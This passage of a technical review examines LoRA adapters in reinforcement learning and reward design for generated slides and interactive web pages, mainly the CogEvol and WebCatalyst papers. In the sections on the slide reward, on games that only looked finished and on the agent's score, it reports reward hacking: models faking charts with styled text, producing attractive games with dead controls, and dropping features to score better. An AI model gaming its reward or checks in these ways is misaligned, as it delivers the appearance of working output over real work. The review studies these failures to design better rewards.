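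The ranking is uncertain because four of the six test sets have only 30 or 40 questions and the paper gives one result per method. LoRA averaged 43.9 at rank 16 but 42.5 at rank 32. Extra rank should not hurt, so differences of 1.4 points may well be noise, and the gap between LoRA and full training was only 2.4 points. On a 7B model, LoRA and DoRA averaged almost the same (54.8 and 55.0), and the paper has no result for full training at that size.

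All methods in the main comparison also used the same learning rate. If Thinking Machines is right that the best rates for LoRA and full training differ by a factor of 10, that rate cannot have been the best for both. Yin and colleagues tried other rates for standard LoRA, but only lower ones.

### Why PiSSA collapsed

Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into simple components, ordered from strongest to weakest. PiSSA moves the strongest components of $W$ into the adapter and freezes the rest. This leaves the model's behaviour unchanged at the start, and training then acts on the strongest components.

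PiSSA forces weight changes into the strongest directions of the weight matrices, which Yin and colleagues argue conflicts with the way RL works. They cite earlier research in which RL mostly changed weights outside those directions, leaving the model's main structure intact. With PiSSA, the model's accuracy fell almost to zero.

MiLoRA tests this explanation because it starts from the weakest components, where RL supposedly makes most of its changes. It collapsed too, although less completely. Yin and colleagues found that the changes to its weights had concentrated in the strongest direction instead. They suggest that the weakest components are too close to zero to really constrain training, and that the gradient then moves the adapter towards the strong directions. But standard LoRA starts at exactly zero and did not collapse, so this account is incomplete.

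PiSSA may have failed simply because its updates were too large. In standard LoRA, $B$ starts at zero, so early changes to $A$ hardly affect the model. In PiSSA, both matrices start with large values, so the same learning rate changes their product much more. Yin and colleagues also trained without a KL penalty, and adding one might have slowed the drift. Large updates would explain PiSSA's failure better than MiLoRA's, because MiLoRA's matrices start small. Training PiSSA at several lower learning rates would test this explanation.

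### Thirteen trained numbers

Yin and colleagues conclude that RL needs an adapter of a certain minimum size, because rank-1 LoRA and VeRA brought almost no improvement. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, report large improvements from far smaller adapters. Their method, TinyLoRA, adds this product to each frozen matrix $W$:

$$U\Sigma M V^\top, \qquad M = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u.$$

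$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ contain the strongest components of $W$, and the main experiments used only the top two. The $P_i$ are small, fixed random matrices. Training changes only the numbers $v_1, \dots, v_u$, which many weight matrices can share. If all the matrices share the same 13 numbers, the whole update fits in 26 bytes, although it still changes every adapted matrix.

PiSSA supposedly failed at RL because it changes the strongest directions. TinyLoRA confines all its changes to those directions and succeeds, so they are unlikely to be unsuitable for RL in themselves.

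The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests after GRPO, with the number of trained parameters in brackets. The scores for untrained and fully trained models come from another project, so those runs may differ in other ways.

| Model | Untrained | Smallest adapter | Larger adapter | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 (16) | 45.0 (252) | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 (13) | 53.2 (196) | 55.2 |
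| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 43.7 (196) | 52.8 (392) | 59.5 |

Training 13 parameters gave the 7B instruct model about two thirds of the gain from full training, while training 16 gave the 3B model less than a third. Model size is not the only factor, because training 196 parameters gave the 7B instruct model 87% of the gain but gave the mathematics model of the same size only 29%.

Several differences could explain why these results differ from Yin and colleagues'. Morris and colleagues used larger models and, for each adapter size, tried seven learning rates and chose the one with the best average over three runs. They also suggest that their instruct models already had the knowledge to solve the problems and mainly had to learn a different style of answering, such as writing longer solutions. Yin and colleagues' model already wrote long solutions, so it had less to gain from a change of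 style, and RL probably had to teach it something harder.

Some of the improvement may have come from the answer format. The paper reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 76% on GSM8K before training and 91% with 13 trained parameters. Elsewhere, it reports 88.2% for the same untrained model, which would make the gain less than four points. A different prompt or answer format could explain the 12-point difference between the two untrained scores.

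Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and Llama models barely improved when fewer than five parameters were trained. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems during its original training.

SFT benefited much less than RL from tiny adapters. On GSM8K, it reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, whereas RL reached 91% and 95%. Morris and colleagues explain that SFT doesn't distinguish the parts of an example that matter from those that don't, so the adapter has to learn the example's wording along with its method. In RL, the effects of features unrelated to the reward tend to cancel out. They add that SFT on the model's own outputs might behave differently.

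### Moving the adapter from SFT to RL

A developer who used LoRA for SFT can start RL by continuing to train the same $A$ and $B$. Alternatively, they can merge the adapter into the base weights to get $W_{\text{SFT}} = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, freeze the result, and add a new adapter whose $B$ starts at zero.

Continuing to train the SFT adapter during RL is simpler than starting a fresh one, and it leaves one small file that works with the original model. But the weight changes from both stages then have to fit within the same rank. The learning rate also needs care because $B$ is no longer zero, so the first RL updates may have a larger effect than they would in a fresh adapter.

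Merging the SFT adapter into the model before RL lets the developer use a high rank for SFT and a low one for RL, and the combined change can have a rank up to the sum of the two. However, merging creates a new full-sized copy of the model and introduces some rounding. In the usual 16-bit format, a change of less than about 0.2% of a weight's value is lost. Keeping the SFT adapter frozen and loading the RL adapter alongside it is mathematically equivalent and avoids this rounding.

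The choice also affects the reference model for the KL penalty. With LoRA, the training program can often obtain that model by switching the adapter off, without loading a second copy. After a merge, switching off the new adapter leaves the SFT model, which is the intended reference.

If the developer continues training the SFT adapter during RL, switching the adapter off restores the model from before SFT. Suppose SFT raised the probability of an opening brace from 0.30 to 0.99. At the first step of RL, the penalty $D$ for writing the brace is about 0.50 if the reference is the older model, and 0 if it is the SFT model. Using the older model therefore pushes the probability back down. If training uses a KL penalty, the developer has to save a frozen copy of the SFT adapter and use it for the reference. The copy takes little memory, but its absence is easy to overlook because training still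 runs while the model drifts back towards its old format.

### Adapters for structured output

A small experiment shows that RL with LoRA can improve structured output. *Fine-tuning a 350M Model for Better Structured Outputs in 100 GRPO Steps*, a Hugging Face post by Monigatti, burtenshaw and Paniego, describes training Liquid AI's LFM2.5-350M on about 500 examples with a free GPU. Training updated about 6 million adapter parameters, and the rewards were for valid formatting, the right number of fields and compliance with the schema.

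Their test was Liquid AI's *IFStruct* (2026), in which a model must write a few invented items, such as two pancake recipes, in JSON or YAML, another text format for data. An answer passes only if it meets every structural requirement, including field names, types, permitted values and the number of items. The content is not graded, so a nonsensical recipe can pass.

The model's overall pass rate rose from 22.6% to 29.7%, still below Qwen3.5-2B's 33.15%. Its pass rate on JSON rose from 18.0% to 31.9%, while its pass rate on YAML hardly changed.

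Liquid AI ran GRPO on the same model with its own training examples and raised the pass rate from 21.1% to 44.9%. The difference from Monigatti and colleagues' result is weak evidence about the effect of adapters, because the training data also differed and Liquid AI does not state whether it used an adapter. Liquid AI's model also improved from 56.1 to 68.0 on the text part of Singh and colleagues' benchmark, which does check values. That score combines several measures, so better formatting could explain much of the gain.

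*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) comes closer to testing how small an adapter can be, using database queries and programs. The researchers first trained Qwen3.5-4B using RL and a rank-64 LoRA adapter, then used this model as a teacher for a copy with a TinyLoRA adapter. The copy wrote its own answers, and the teacher supplied a training signal for every token. In the SQL task, the models could query the database for up to five turns before answering. The reward was 1 for the right result, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a malformed query.

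Across SQL, programming, mathematics and general knowledge, the copies kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. The SQL copy came close to its teacher, so a very small adapter can store much of what a model learns from RL about writing queries. It is less clear that RL can find such an adapter without a teacher. In mathematics, Zhu and colleagues got about 10% higher rewards with the teacher than by applying RL directly to TinyLoRA for the same number of steps. Their main results do not include a comparison with full training, so the rank-64 teacher may have fallen short of it.

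The missing experiment would compare full training with LoRA on structured tasks such as SQL, interactive web pages and JSON extraction with difficult schemas, using the same model, examples and reward. Researchers would try ranks such as 1, 16 and 64, tune the learning rate for each method, and score validity and content separately. They would also start RL both from the released model and from a single SFT checkpoint, so that a weakness in the SFT adapter would not look like a weakness in RL.

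If the information argument is right, LoRA should match full training in the RL stage on all of these tasks, and any gap should appear in SFT on large datasets. If adapter size matters mainly when a model has to learn something new, low-rank adapters should do well on JSON, which most models already know, and worse on a rare language such as Ballerina.

The experiment would need repeated runs to detect the 2.4-point gap that Yin and colleagues report between LoRA and full training. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points, Kirouane and Petrocheilos's formula implies about 15 runs per method.

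## Measuring interaction with a scripted browser

No parser or database can check whether a quiz page works when a pupil uses it. A scripted probe tries to do this with a fixed program that operates the page's controls in a browser and records what changes. *CogEvol* makes the fullest case for this method, and its rule is that "interactivity must be measured, not judged". During development of its 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter models, a reward based on screenshots produced games that looked good but did not work.

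The models take a description of a lesson and write either a slide or an interactive page in a single pass. A slide is a JSON object that lists text boxes, shapes, tables and charts with their positions on a canvas of 1,000 by 562 units. A page is a complete HTML file and can be a simulation, a diagram, a game, a code exercise, a 3D scene or a structured lesson. The larger model has served OpenMAIC, an open-source teaching application, since August 2026.

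### What supervised fine-tuning taught

The slide format is hard to guess. The developers asked the released Qwen3.8-27B, the starting point for their larger model, for 120 slides. It returned 118 answers that parsed as JSON, but the renderer rejected all 120 because the model had invented its own field names. A clean-up program that renames common alternatives and fills in missing defaults made 118 of the slides display. A model judge gave them 91.7 out of 100 for content but 41.5 for layout. The developers still use the clean-up program with their trained models, so it continues to handle part of the format. SFT raised the average slide score from 66.6 to 79.5.

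The SFT data contain 53,687 examples, of which 32,816 are slides and 20,871 are pages. For the slides, two Gemini models answered briefs based on real requests. The developers kept an answer only if it parsed, fitted the schema, rendered and passed a model judge's review, and they included each of the 1,989 hardest examples three times.

The developers collected 119,122 pages that an earlier production model had written and ran each one in a browser. Of those that completed the test, about 22% crashed, lacked required controls or did not respond to any input. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote the failed pages, and the developers kept the rewrites that passed. At first, the test recognised controls only by names typical of sliders, so it rejected working pages that used menus or checkboxes. Correcting this recovered 4,412 pages, a fifth of the usable total.

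SFT taught both formats well after the developers corrected the training mixture. In the first attempt, the model often confused slides with pages, and only 61.7% of its slide answers followed the slide format. With fewer pages in the mixture and separate instructions for each page type, 97.5% of the 4B model's slide answers followed it.

Page quality, however, fell with training. Qwen3.6-27B's page score was 88.4 after 6,710 training updates, 83.7 after 10,711 and about 73.5 after 13,421. Qwen3.8-27B's score fell from 78.3 before SFT to 73.2 after it, and its score on games fell by 17.9 points. These results don't establish the developers' conclusion that SFT cannot raise interactive quality, because the scores come from an early version of the reward. The developers later replaced that version, and they give no score for the released model under the new one. The training examples were also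 unbalanced: 69.8% of the pages were simulations, 2.4% were code exercises and none were 3D scenes. A better mixture might have led to a smaller decline.

### The reward for slides

The developers then ran GRPO in two stages, first on slides and then on pages, with eight outputs per request. The slide reward is

$$R_{\text{slide}} = 0.6\,J + 0.4\,G,$$

where $J$ is a model judge's score for the content of the rendered slide and $G$ is a score from geometric rules. Both run from 0 to 5. The rules measure how much of the canvas the slide uses, whether elements collide, whether tables overflow and whether charts have sensible proportions.

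Computed rules can also be exploited. The model learned to fake charts with styled text, which the chart rules did not cover, and did so until the developers added a penalty. The rules went through five versions, each closing a gap the model had found.

A coordinate-conversion bug also weakened the rules for a while. At the worst point, content had risen by 0.46 points, layout had fallen by 0.31, and 45% of slides had a severely broken layout. The reward weights may also have contributed, because even if the rule score had fallen by the same 0.31, the reward would still have risen by about 0.15 (0.6 × 0.46 − 0.4 × 0.31). After the bug fix, a 4B model improved on both content and layout.

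*AeSlides* (2026) trains a slide model on computed layout measures and reports that rewards from model judges were unreliable. But layout measures don't show whether a slide covers the lesson, so *CogEvol* keeps a judge for content.

Groups with equal scores were another difficulty because they produce no gradient. The developers add a random amount of up to 0.03 to each advantage to create one, but these amounts are unrelated to slide quality, so the model learns only noise from such a group. Varying the briefs helped more. When all the briefs came from a single generator, the eight slides in each group received similar scores, and within 200 steps the model was worse than it had been after SFT.

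### The reward for pages

The page reward has five terms. A program converts each into a defect score from 0 (no fault) to 1.

| Term | How it is scored | Weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality, $d_v$ | Model judge, from a desktop screenshot | 0.4 | 33% |
| Content, $d_c$ | Model judge, from the screenshot and the page's code | 0.3 | 25% |
| Tablet screen, $d_t$ | Model judge, with a checklist of defects | 0.1 | 8% |
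| Phone screen, $d_p$ | Model judge, with the same checklist | 0.1 | 8% |
| Interactivity, $d_i$ | Scripted probe | 0.3 | 25% |

The reward is one minus the weighted average of the defects:

$$R_{\text{page}} = 1 - \frac{0.4\,d_v + 0.3\,d_c + 0.1\,d_t + 0.1\,d_p + 0.3\,d_i}{1.2}.$$

Scores from model judges therefore still carry three quarters of the weight. A page on which nothing responds loses only 0.25 for interactivity. If every other defect score is 0.3, the page's reward is 0.525, which may be higher than the reward for an ugly page that works. So the developers added a gate that sets the whole reward to zero for completely unusable pages.

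The judges' prompts also had to be revised. Under the first prompts, pages from a Qwen3.8-27B model averaged 4.88 out of 5 for scientific correctness, and 91% got full marks, so GRPO had almost no score differences to use. After the developers defined each score in the prompt, the average fell to 3.54, and only 3% of pages got full marks.

### How the probe works

The probe opens each page in Chromium and presses any controls it finds that start a simulation or advance a diagram. It takes the screenshots for the judges only after this, because many simulations show an empty canvas until someone presses "Start". It then operates the remaining buttons, sliders, menus and drawing areas and records whether anything changes.

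The hard part is telling a response to an action from a change that would have happened anyway. The first version of the probe compared the page's visible text and layout before and after each action. In a simulation of the planets with a running clock beside it, this version would report a response even if the speed slider did nothing, because the clock changes every second. It could also miss a real response, because the planets move inside a canvas, which the page's code paints directly and which contains no text or layout elements.

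The current version of the probe records the type of operation, the coordinates and the colour each time the page draws a shape or an image. Before it operates the controls, it leaves the page alone for a fixed interval and records what the page draws unprompted. It then counts only drawing beyond this baseline as a response. The probe would also have to compare how fast new drawings appear, because a planet on a slow orbit keeps reaching positions that it did not reach during the quiet interval, and subtracting the exact drawings would not remove these. *CogEvol* does not explain this detail. For 3D scenes, which browsers draw differently, the probe compares samples of the picture under different inputs.

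The interactivity score combines four signals: the number of input handlers the page registers, excess drawing, the share of controls that respond, and activity in 3D scenes. The handler count is the easiest to exploit, because a page can register handlers that do nothing.

A script cannot properly test controls that require understanding, such as cards that a pupil must drag into the right slots. The probe detects these controls, skips them and excludes them from the response rate. Similarly, the scoring guide in *Cookie-Bench* (2026), a test of generated web pages, instructs the judge not to assume that an untested feature is broken. Excluding these controls avoids penalising a page for what the probe cannot test, but it gives a model an incentive to use more of them.

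The gate sets the reward to zero in four cases:

- The probe has operated every control it can, and nothing has changed.
- A simulation's canvas is still blank after the probe has pressed "Start".
- The canvas is blank on a tablet or phone screen.
- A game has a single operable control, and that control never changes the page.

A page can avoid the first case with one working control. Suppose a page has ten controls and only the "Help" button works. If the interactivity score depended only on the share of controls that respond, $d_i$ would be 0.9 and the page would lose 0.225, so it could still earn up to 0.775.

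The probe is more repeatable than the judges. When the developers scored the same 500 pages three times, the interactivity score was identical on 93% of them, while the score for scientific correctness was identical on 56%. The probe is also faster, averaging 7.5 seconds per page for the 4B model and 13 seconds for the 27B model, compared with about 35 and 60 seconds for the judges. The developers estimate that a general-purpose agent would need at least five minutes per page, although *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* trains with a model that uses the page.

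### Games that only looked finished

The developers added the always-on probe and the gate only after training had gone wrong. Their first two rounds of RL on pages raised the 4B model's score by 4.8 points when it was tested with the correct requests. They had initially measured a gain of 11.6 points, but the test program had been sending the model a general template instead of the lesson topic. Much of the apparent gain was therefore in how well the model handled the template.

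Games were the weakest page type, so the developers made them a third of the training batch in the next run, the largest share of any type. The extra training lowered the game score by 12.1 points, while every other type given extra weight improved. The game score had not changed in the first run, which contained few games.

The developers traced this to the reward, which at that point scored only still images. A game with an attractive opening screen and a dead "Start" button could score nearly as high as a working game, and implementing the game's rules added nothing to the reward. This is reward hacking, though it required no clever trick, because the model could increase its reward just by improving how the game looked.

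To test the explanation, they added the probe and the gate and trained again from the same checkpoint, with the same data and schedule. The game score now rose by 5.8 points, the score for 3D scenes rose by 15.9, and the overall page score rose from 54.2 to 61.7. The paper's table of final results gives slightly different game scores of 48.0 before this stage and 54.5 after it. Under the same scoring, training with the old reward led to 37.3. By either set of figures, the new reward led to a game score 17 or 18 points higher than the old one did. They ran each reward only once, but the result at 27B supports the same conclusion.

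The 27B model trained with the old reward seemed only mediocre at games under the old scoring, with a loss of 9.7 points, but its loss was about 36 points under the new scoring. The table compares it with the released model, which was trained with the same recipe but the new reward.

| Page type | Test pages | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations | 197 | 64.7 | 64.4 |
| Structured lessons | 133 | 67.2 | 66.1 |
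| Diagrams | 72 | 66.0 | 64.4 |
| Games | 60 | 18.8 | 57.6 |
| 3D scenes | 20 | 57.6 | 64.8 |
| Code exercises | 18 | 59.1 | 53.6 |
| All pages | 500 | 59.6 | 63.7 |

None of the new model's pages failed the gate. If the two models' working games were about equally good, roughly two thirds of the old model's games must have scored zero.

The old reward did better on four of the six page types. Excluding games, the old model averages 65.1 and the new one 64.5, so the whole improvement at 27B comes from games. This makes sense if the other types rarely break completely, but it limits the case for the probe, which at this size prevented severe failures on 12% of the pages and helped little on the rest.

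The developers added the probe and the gate at the same time, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The interactivity term alone lowers a dead page's score by up to 0.25, which may exceed most score differences between eight pages for the same request. A run with the term but without the gate would show whether the gate is necessary.

### Agreement with people

To check whether the reward matched human judgment, the developers collected human ratings of 128 pages. Two models had each generated eight pages for each of eight requests. The ratings ran from 0 to 5 and combined design, interaction, teaching value and correctness. The Spearman correlation between the ratings and the reward was 0.749, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pages in the same order and 0 that the rankings were unrelated.

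The two main judges alone reached 0.741, so the probe, the gate and the screen-size checks together added only 0.008. With an older model as judge, the same three parts added 0.057. The Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves and not just their order, fell from 0.715 to 0.675 when the developers added these parts.

This small gain is consistent with the result on the games, because a check can add little on ordinary pages and still matter a great deal once a model is training against the reward. The gate caught only 18 of the 128 rated pages. Most of the old-reward model's games, by contrast, were probably dead, because training had driven the model towards pages that the judges could not tell from working ones.

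The correlation of 0.749 probably overstates how well the reward guides training. The developers also used agreement with people to choose among judge prompts, which favours prompts that happen to suit the rated pages. The sample also mixes pages from a weak model and a strong one, which are easy to rank. In GRPO, the reward has to rank eight pages that one model wrote for the same request, which is harder. The sample contains 16 such groups, so the developers could have calculated the correlation within each, but they report only the overall figure.

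*CogEvol* describes the gate as deliberately harsher than a person, because 13 of the 18 pages it set to zero had human ratings above zero. But people evidently thought those 18 pages were bad too, since they rated them only 0.32 out of 5 on average, compared with about 1.25 for the whole sample.

The developers' staff also tested pages by hand, 24 from the system before the fix and 30 from the new model. The share of unusable pages fell from 25% to 10%, and the share of fully usable pages rose from 58% to 67%. Two of the earlier pages did not let the tester in, but all of the later ones did, and all eight games in the second round were playable. These results agree with the automatic scores but are weak evidence on their own. If the two systems were equally good, a difference in unusable pages at least this large would occur by chance about 16% of the time. The requests also differed between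 the two rounds.

The second round shows that the probe can miss unusable pages. The probe flagged none of the new model's 500 test pages as dead, but testers found three of 30 pages unusable. They could enter all 30, so by the developers' definition those three had a blank canvas or a main activity that did not work. If the same share held for the test pages, about 50 of the 500 would be unusable. Testers also found mixed languages in six of 24 pages before the fix and four of 30 after it, a problem that no term in the reward covers.

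### A test that is also the reward

The page test applies the training reward to 500 requests that the developers keep private. The new model was trained on that reward and the old one was not, which gives the new model an advantage when the test compares them. The gap of almost 39 points on games is too large to dismiss for that reason, but no human has checked how many of the 60 games in each set are playable.

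Comparisons with other companies' models are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 67.2 and GPT-5.4 scored 66.0, both above CogEvol-27B's 63.7, although 19 and 13 of their pages, respectively, failed on interaction, which CogEvol-27B had been trained to avoid. Qwen3.8-Max scored 35.3, with 204 dead pages out of 500, while pages from the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B failed the gate about 12.5% of the time. The larger model's pages may have been worse, or the test may have penalized an unfamiliar convention. Outsiders can submit a model for scoring, but they cannot inspect the test to find out which. The judge for these pages is Qwen3.8-27B, the model from which CogEvol-27B was made, and it may favour pages that resemble its own.

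The paper's numbers also conflict on whether training on slides improves pages. The text credits slide training at 27B with a gain of 10.4 points on pages. The final results show a small loss:

| Stage | 4B, slides | 4B, pages | 27B, slides | 27B, pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.8 | 52.8 | 79.5 | 61.2 |
| Then RL on slides | 76.8 | 54.2 | 84.8 | 60.5 |
| Then RL on pages | 75.1 | 61.7 | 83.7 | 63.7 |

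The paper puts the loss at 0.6 points and says elsewhere that slide training alone does not improve pages at this size. The 10.4 points most likely come from the old scoring. If so, slide training may have taught the model to make pages look better, and the old reward counted this as a general improvement. This explanation would contradict the paper's claim that all its page scores use the new scoring.

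RL on pages helped the 4B model much more (7.5 points) than the 27B model (3.2 points). The developers also trained the 4B model from SFT with a single RL stage on an equal mixture of slides and pages. It reached 74.1 on slides and 59.0 on pages, slightly below the two separate stages on both. The two rewards did not need a common scale, because GRPO compares only outputs for the same request.

Results on public tests were less favorable. On PresentBench, a test of slides made from source documents, CogEvol-27B scored 50.5, while three proprietary models scored between 51.8 and 53.5. The developers tested pages with EE-Eval, which Wang, Wang and Wen (2026) introduced in *Evaluating Interactivity*. In this test, a language model reads a page's code and lists the states that a learner can reach and the actions that lead from one to another. EE-Eval then compares this map with an ideal one.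 The model trained with the old reward scored 57.96, and the model trained with the new reward scored 57.50. Of the new model's 127 pages, 123 were free of browser errors, compared with 116 for the old model. EE-Eval covers explanations of computer science, so it does not test the games that the new reward fixed.

### A response and the right response

Like the interaction test in *I-WebGenBench*, the probe records that something changed but not whether the change made sense. A quiz that marks the correct answer, "Jupiter", as wrong still counts as working, as does a slider labelled "gravity" that changes only the colour of the sky. The content judge may detect such faults in the code, but then the reward again depends on judgment.

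Wang and colleagues found that running a page does not guarantee a meaningful score. They had people rate 166 interactive explanations and compared the ratings with three automatic methods. For interactivity, the comparison of maps had a correlation of 0.73 with human ratings, and a model that looked at screenshots had 0.53. Browser tests written by a language model had a correlation of −0.60, so pages that people rated higher tended to do worse on the tests. The researchers suggest that brittle tests failed on complicated but good designs. CogEvol's probe is a single program that its developers refined over time, so the negative result does not apply to it directly. The comparison of maps was also less reliable on pages chosen because one feature, such as appearance, was misleadingly strong. On those pages, its correlation with human ratings of interactivity fell to 0.21.

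A script can check whether a page responds correctly if it is given the expected result. *InterWebCoder* (Xiao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to reproduce interactive pages from screenshots of each step. An agent first used real websites and recorded what happened. Another model then built a clean copy of each page, with a test that states the expected result. After a click on "Follow", for example, the button must read "Following" and a confirmation must appear. Half of the reward was the share of checks passed, and the other half was the similarity between screenshots.

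The table gives the percentage of functional checks passed on two public benchmarks that were separate from the reward.

| Training | IWR-Bench | Vision2Web |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6 | 42.2 |
| SFT | 15.8 | 37.2 |
| RL | 31.5 | 48.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 46.4 | 59.3 |

SFT made the pages work less well but was still the better starting point for RL. One reason may be that SFT teaches the model to include the identifiers in the code that the tests use to find each control. In a smaller experiment, the released model included 7% of the required identifiers, and a model fine-tuned on 200 examples included 86%. Without the identifiers, a working button fails its test, and RL gets little useful feedback. These results support how *CogEvol* divides training between SFT and RL, using tests that the developers did not write.

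Xiao and colleagues computed the reward in 2.08 seconds per page, compared with 92 and 130 seconds for two methods that use models to check pages. Overall training was only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, because generating pages and updating the model took most of the remaining time. The method also needs a recorded example and a test for every training task, whereas CogEvol's probe can run on an unseen page.

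*WebGrader* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tried to get expected outcomes without recordings. Its grader reads the request, lists what a user must be able to do, and writes a browser script for each task with the result that should follow. A model judge then compares the recorded evidence with the expected result. The paper tested several graders on 20 working sites and 160 copies with one planted fault each. A grader with fixed rules caught 20% of the faults, a model that used the page caught 60%, and WebGrader's first script caught 65%. After several rounds of corrections based on other sites, WebGrader caught 85% of the faults and accepted 19 of the 20 working sites.

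Chen and colleagues found that the final grader also produced a better model than the first script did. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each, keeping everything else the same. On the public WebGen-Bench, the model trained with the final grader completed 52.0% of functional tests, compared with 44.1% for the model trained with the first script. On a second benchmark, which uses fixed browser tests, they passed 39.9% and 33.5%, respectively. The final grader still missed about a fifth of the faults that appeared only after four or more steps, and its verdicts depend on how a model interprets the evidence.

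## Judging interaction with a model that uses the page

A scripted probe can press every key in a game without playing it. In Snake, for example, a player has to see where the food is and turn at the right moment, and a script that presses the arrow keys in a fixed order soon hits a wall. Some researchers therefore think that judging a page people use for more than a click or two requires an agent, which is a model that reads the request, looks at the screen and chooses each action. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* describes WebCatalyst, the fullest attempt to train on such judgments.

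### How the agent plays and scores a game

WebCatalyst starts from a released model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and has no SFT stage of its own. The developers turned Reddit posts about browser games into requests, and the model wrote five pages for each of 640 requests.

The agent opens each page in a browser and uses it for up to eight turns. Before each turn it receives the request, a screenshot, a list of the page's controls, the start of the source code and a record of its earlier actions. It can click, type, hold keys, move the mouse, wait or stop. The browser's clock stops while the agent chooses an action, so a falling block, for example, does not land before the agent can respond.

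A first judge scores each step using the screenshots taken before and after it and the browser's record of the action. The record helps the judge distinguish a page that didn't respond to a click from an agent that missed the button. A chess game that clearly rejects an illegal move can still score well.

A second judge scores the whole session from 0 to 100. It sees the request, the actions and the first judge's scores and descriptions, but no screenshots. Reliable interaction and fit to the request count for 20% each, appearance and visual stability for 15% each, and clear feedback, legibility and progress for 10% each. The judge can also cap the total. A game whose "Start" button does nothing gets at most 35, and a game whose main activity is blocked gets at most 60.

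### Games that worked better and looked worse

The developers added the parts of their method one at a time. The table gives accuracy on WebGen-Bench, a test of ordinary websites, and scores on 156 small games from Cookie-Bench. The total for games is the average of the appearance and function scores.

| Training | WebGen-Bench | Games, appearance | Games, function | Games, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
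| None | 48.8 | 81.5 | 56.1 | 68.8 |
| Agent's score alone | 52.2 | 71.3 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| With the released model's pages as reference | 55.5 | 82.7 | 57.3 | 70.0 |
| With GPT-5.5's pages as reference | 56.8 | 82.3 | 58.2 | 70.3 |
| With GPT-5.5's pages and code credit | 56.9 | 87.5 | 63.2 | 75.3 |

Training on the agent's score alone raised function by 4.4 points but lowered appearance by 10.2, so the games became worse overall. The model had simplified its pages and left out features, which made the rest easier to operate. The developers blame judges that overlook visual damage when a page works better, but the score's weights probably contributed too, because a ten-point loss in appearance lowers the session score by 1.5 points, while ten-point gains in reliability and fit to the request raise it by 4. Accuracy on WebGen-Bench rose in the same run, so a developer who tested only ordinary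 websites would have missed the problem.

The correction subtracts points from a page that looks worse than a reference page:

$$r = \frac{R - D}{100},$$

where $R$ is the session score and $D$ is a penalty from 0 to 100. Before training, GPT-5.5 writes a page for each request and the agent plays it. The program then picks the best-scoring screenshot from each session, and a judge compares the two for layout, visual hierarchy and completeness. If the new page looks at least as good, $D$ is 0. Suppose a plain game has a session score of 78 and a penalty of 20, and a richer game has a score of 70 and a penalty of 4. The plain game earns 0.58 and the richer one 0.66, so the order reverses.

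With this correction, appearance recovered to 82.3, but function fell from 60.5 to 58.2, losing about half of the functional gain in games. Accuracy on ordinary websites kept rising. References from the released model worked almost as well at first, but several scores declined later in training. The comparison uses only the best screenshot from each session, so a game with an attractive title screen could score well even if the rest of it looks plain.

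### Crediting the code that worked

GRPO normally gives every token of a page the same advantage. WebCatalyst instead varies the advantage according to which code ran when an action succeeded. During each click, key press or mouse movement, the browser records the call stack, which lists the function now running and the chain of calls that led to it. The training program keeps the call stacks from actions that the first judge counted as successful and matches the functions in them to the tokens that define those functions. It doesn't penalize particular tokens for failed actions, because the cause may be missing code, as when a button has no handler.

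Let $A$ be the page's advantage and $d_k$ the call depth of token $k$, which is 0 for the innermost function, 1 for its caller and so on. If several records include the token, the smallest depth counts. The token's weight and its new advantage are

$$w_k = 1 + \beta\,\operatorname{sgn}(A)\,\gamma^{d_k}, \qquad \hat A_k = A\,\frac{w_k}{\operatorname{mean}(w)},$$

with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. Code outside every successful record has a weight of 1. Dividing by the mean weight keeps the average advantage of the page's tokens at $A$.

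Suppose the agent clicks "Jupiter" in a quiz game. The click runs `onClick`, which calls `checkAnswer`, which calls `addPoint`. In a page of 1,000 tokens, the advantages would be:

| Code | Tokens | Depth | Weight if $A = +1$ | Advantage if $A = +1$ | Advantage if $A = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `addPoint` | 100 | 0 | 1.5 | +1.37 | −0.55 |
| `checkAnswer` | 50 | 1 | 1.45 | +1.33 | −0.61 |
| `onClick` | 50 | 2 | 1.405 | +1.29 | −0.66 |
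| Everything else | 800 | – | 1 | +0.92 | −1.10 |

`addPoint` gets 50% more credit than the untouched code in a good page and half as much blame in a poor one. The decay matters less, because the advantage changes by only about 0.1 over two calls outward. Useless comments in a good page still receive +0.92, so the method makes the signal more precise but does not isolate the working code. It also carries over the first judge's mistakes. If `addPoint` adds two points for one right answer and the judge does not detect the error, the faulty line gets the largest reward on the page.

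Code credit raised the total score for games from 70.3 to 75.3, and training reached a comparable reward in a little over half as many steps. On ordinary websites, it seems to have sped up training without raising the final score. Accuracy reached 56 to 57% at about step 30 with code credit and about step 70 without it. The appearance score for games rose by 5.2 points, which is harder to explain because the method never traces style rules. Many games draw their graphics with JavaScript, so the traced functions may include drawing code. Chance could also have contributed, since the developers list a single random seed.

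### What the training achieved

The final scores were 75.3 on games and 56.9 on WebGen-Bench, nearly the same as Claude Opus 4.7's 75.1 and 57.0. Ordinary websites improved even though most of the training requests were for games. GPT-5.6 Terra was the player and judge in training, but other models ran both tests, so the gains do not just reflect one judge's preferences. Ordinary websites still often failed in use, and scored only 42.2% on WebGen-Bench's functional tests, up from 33.9%.

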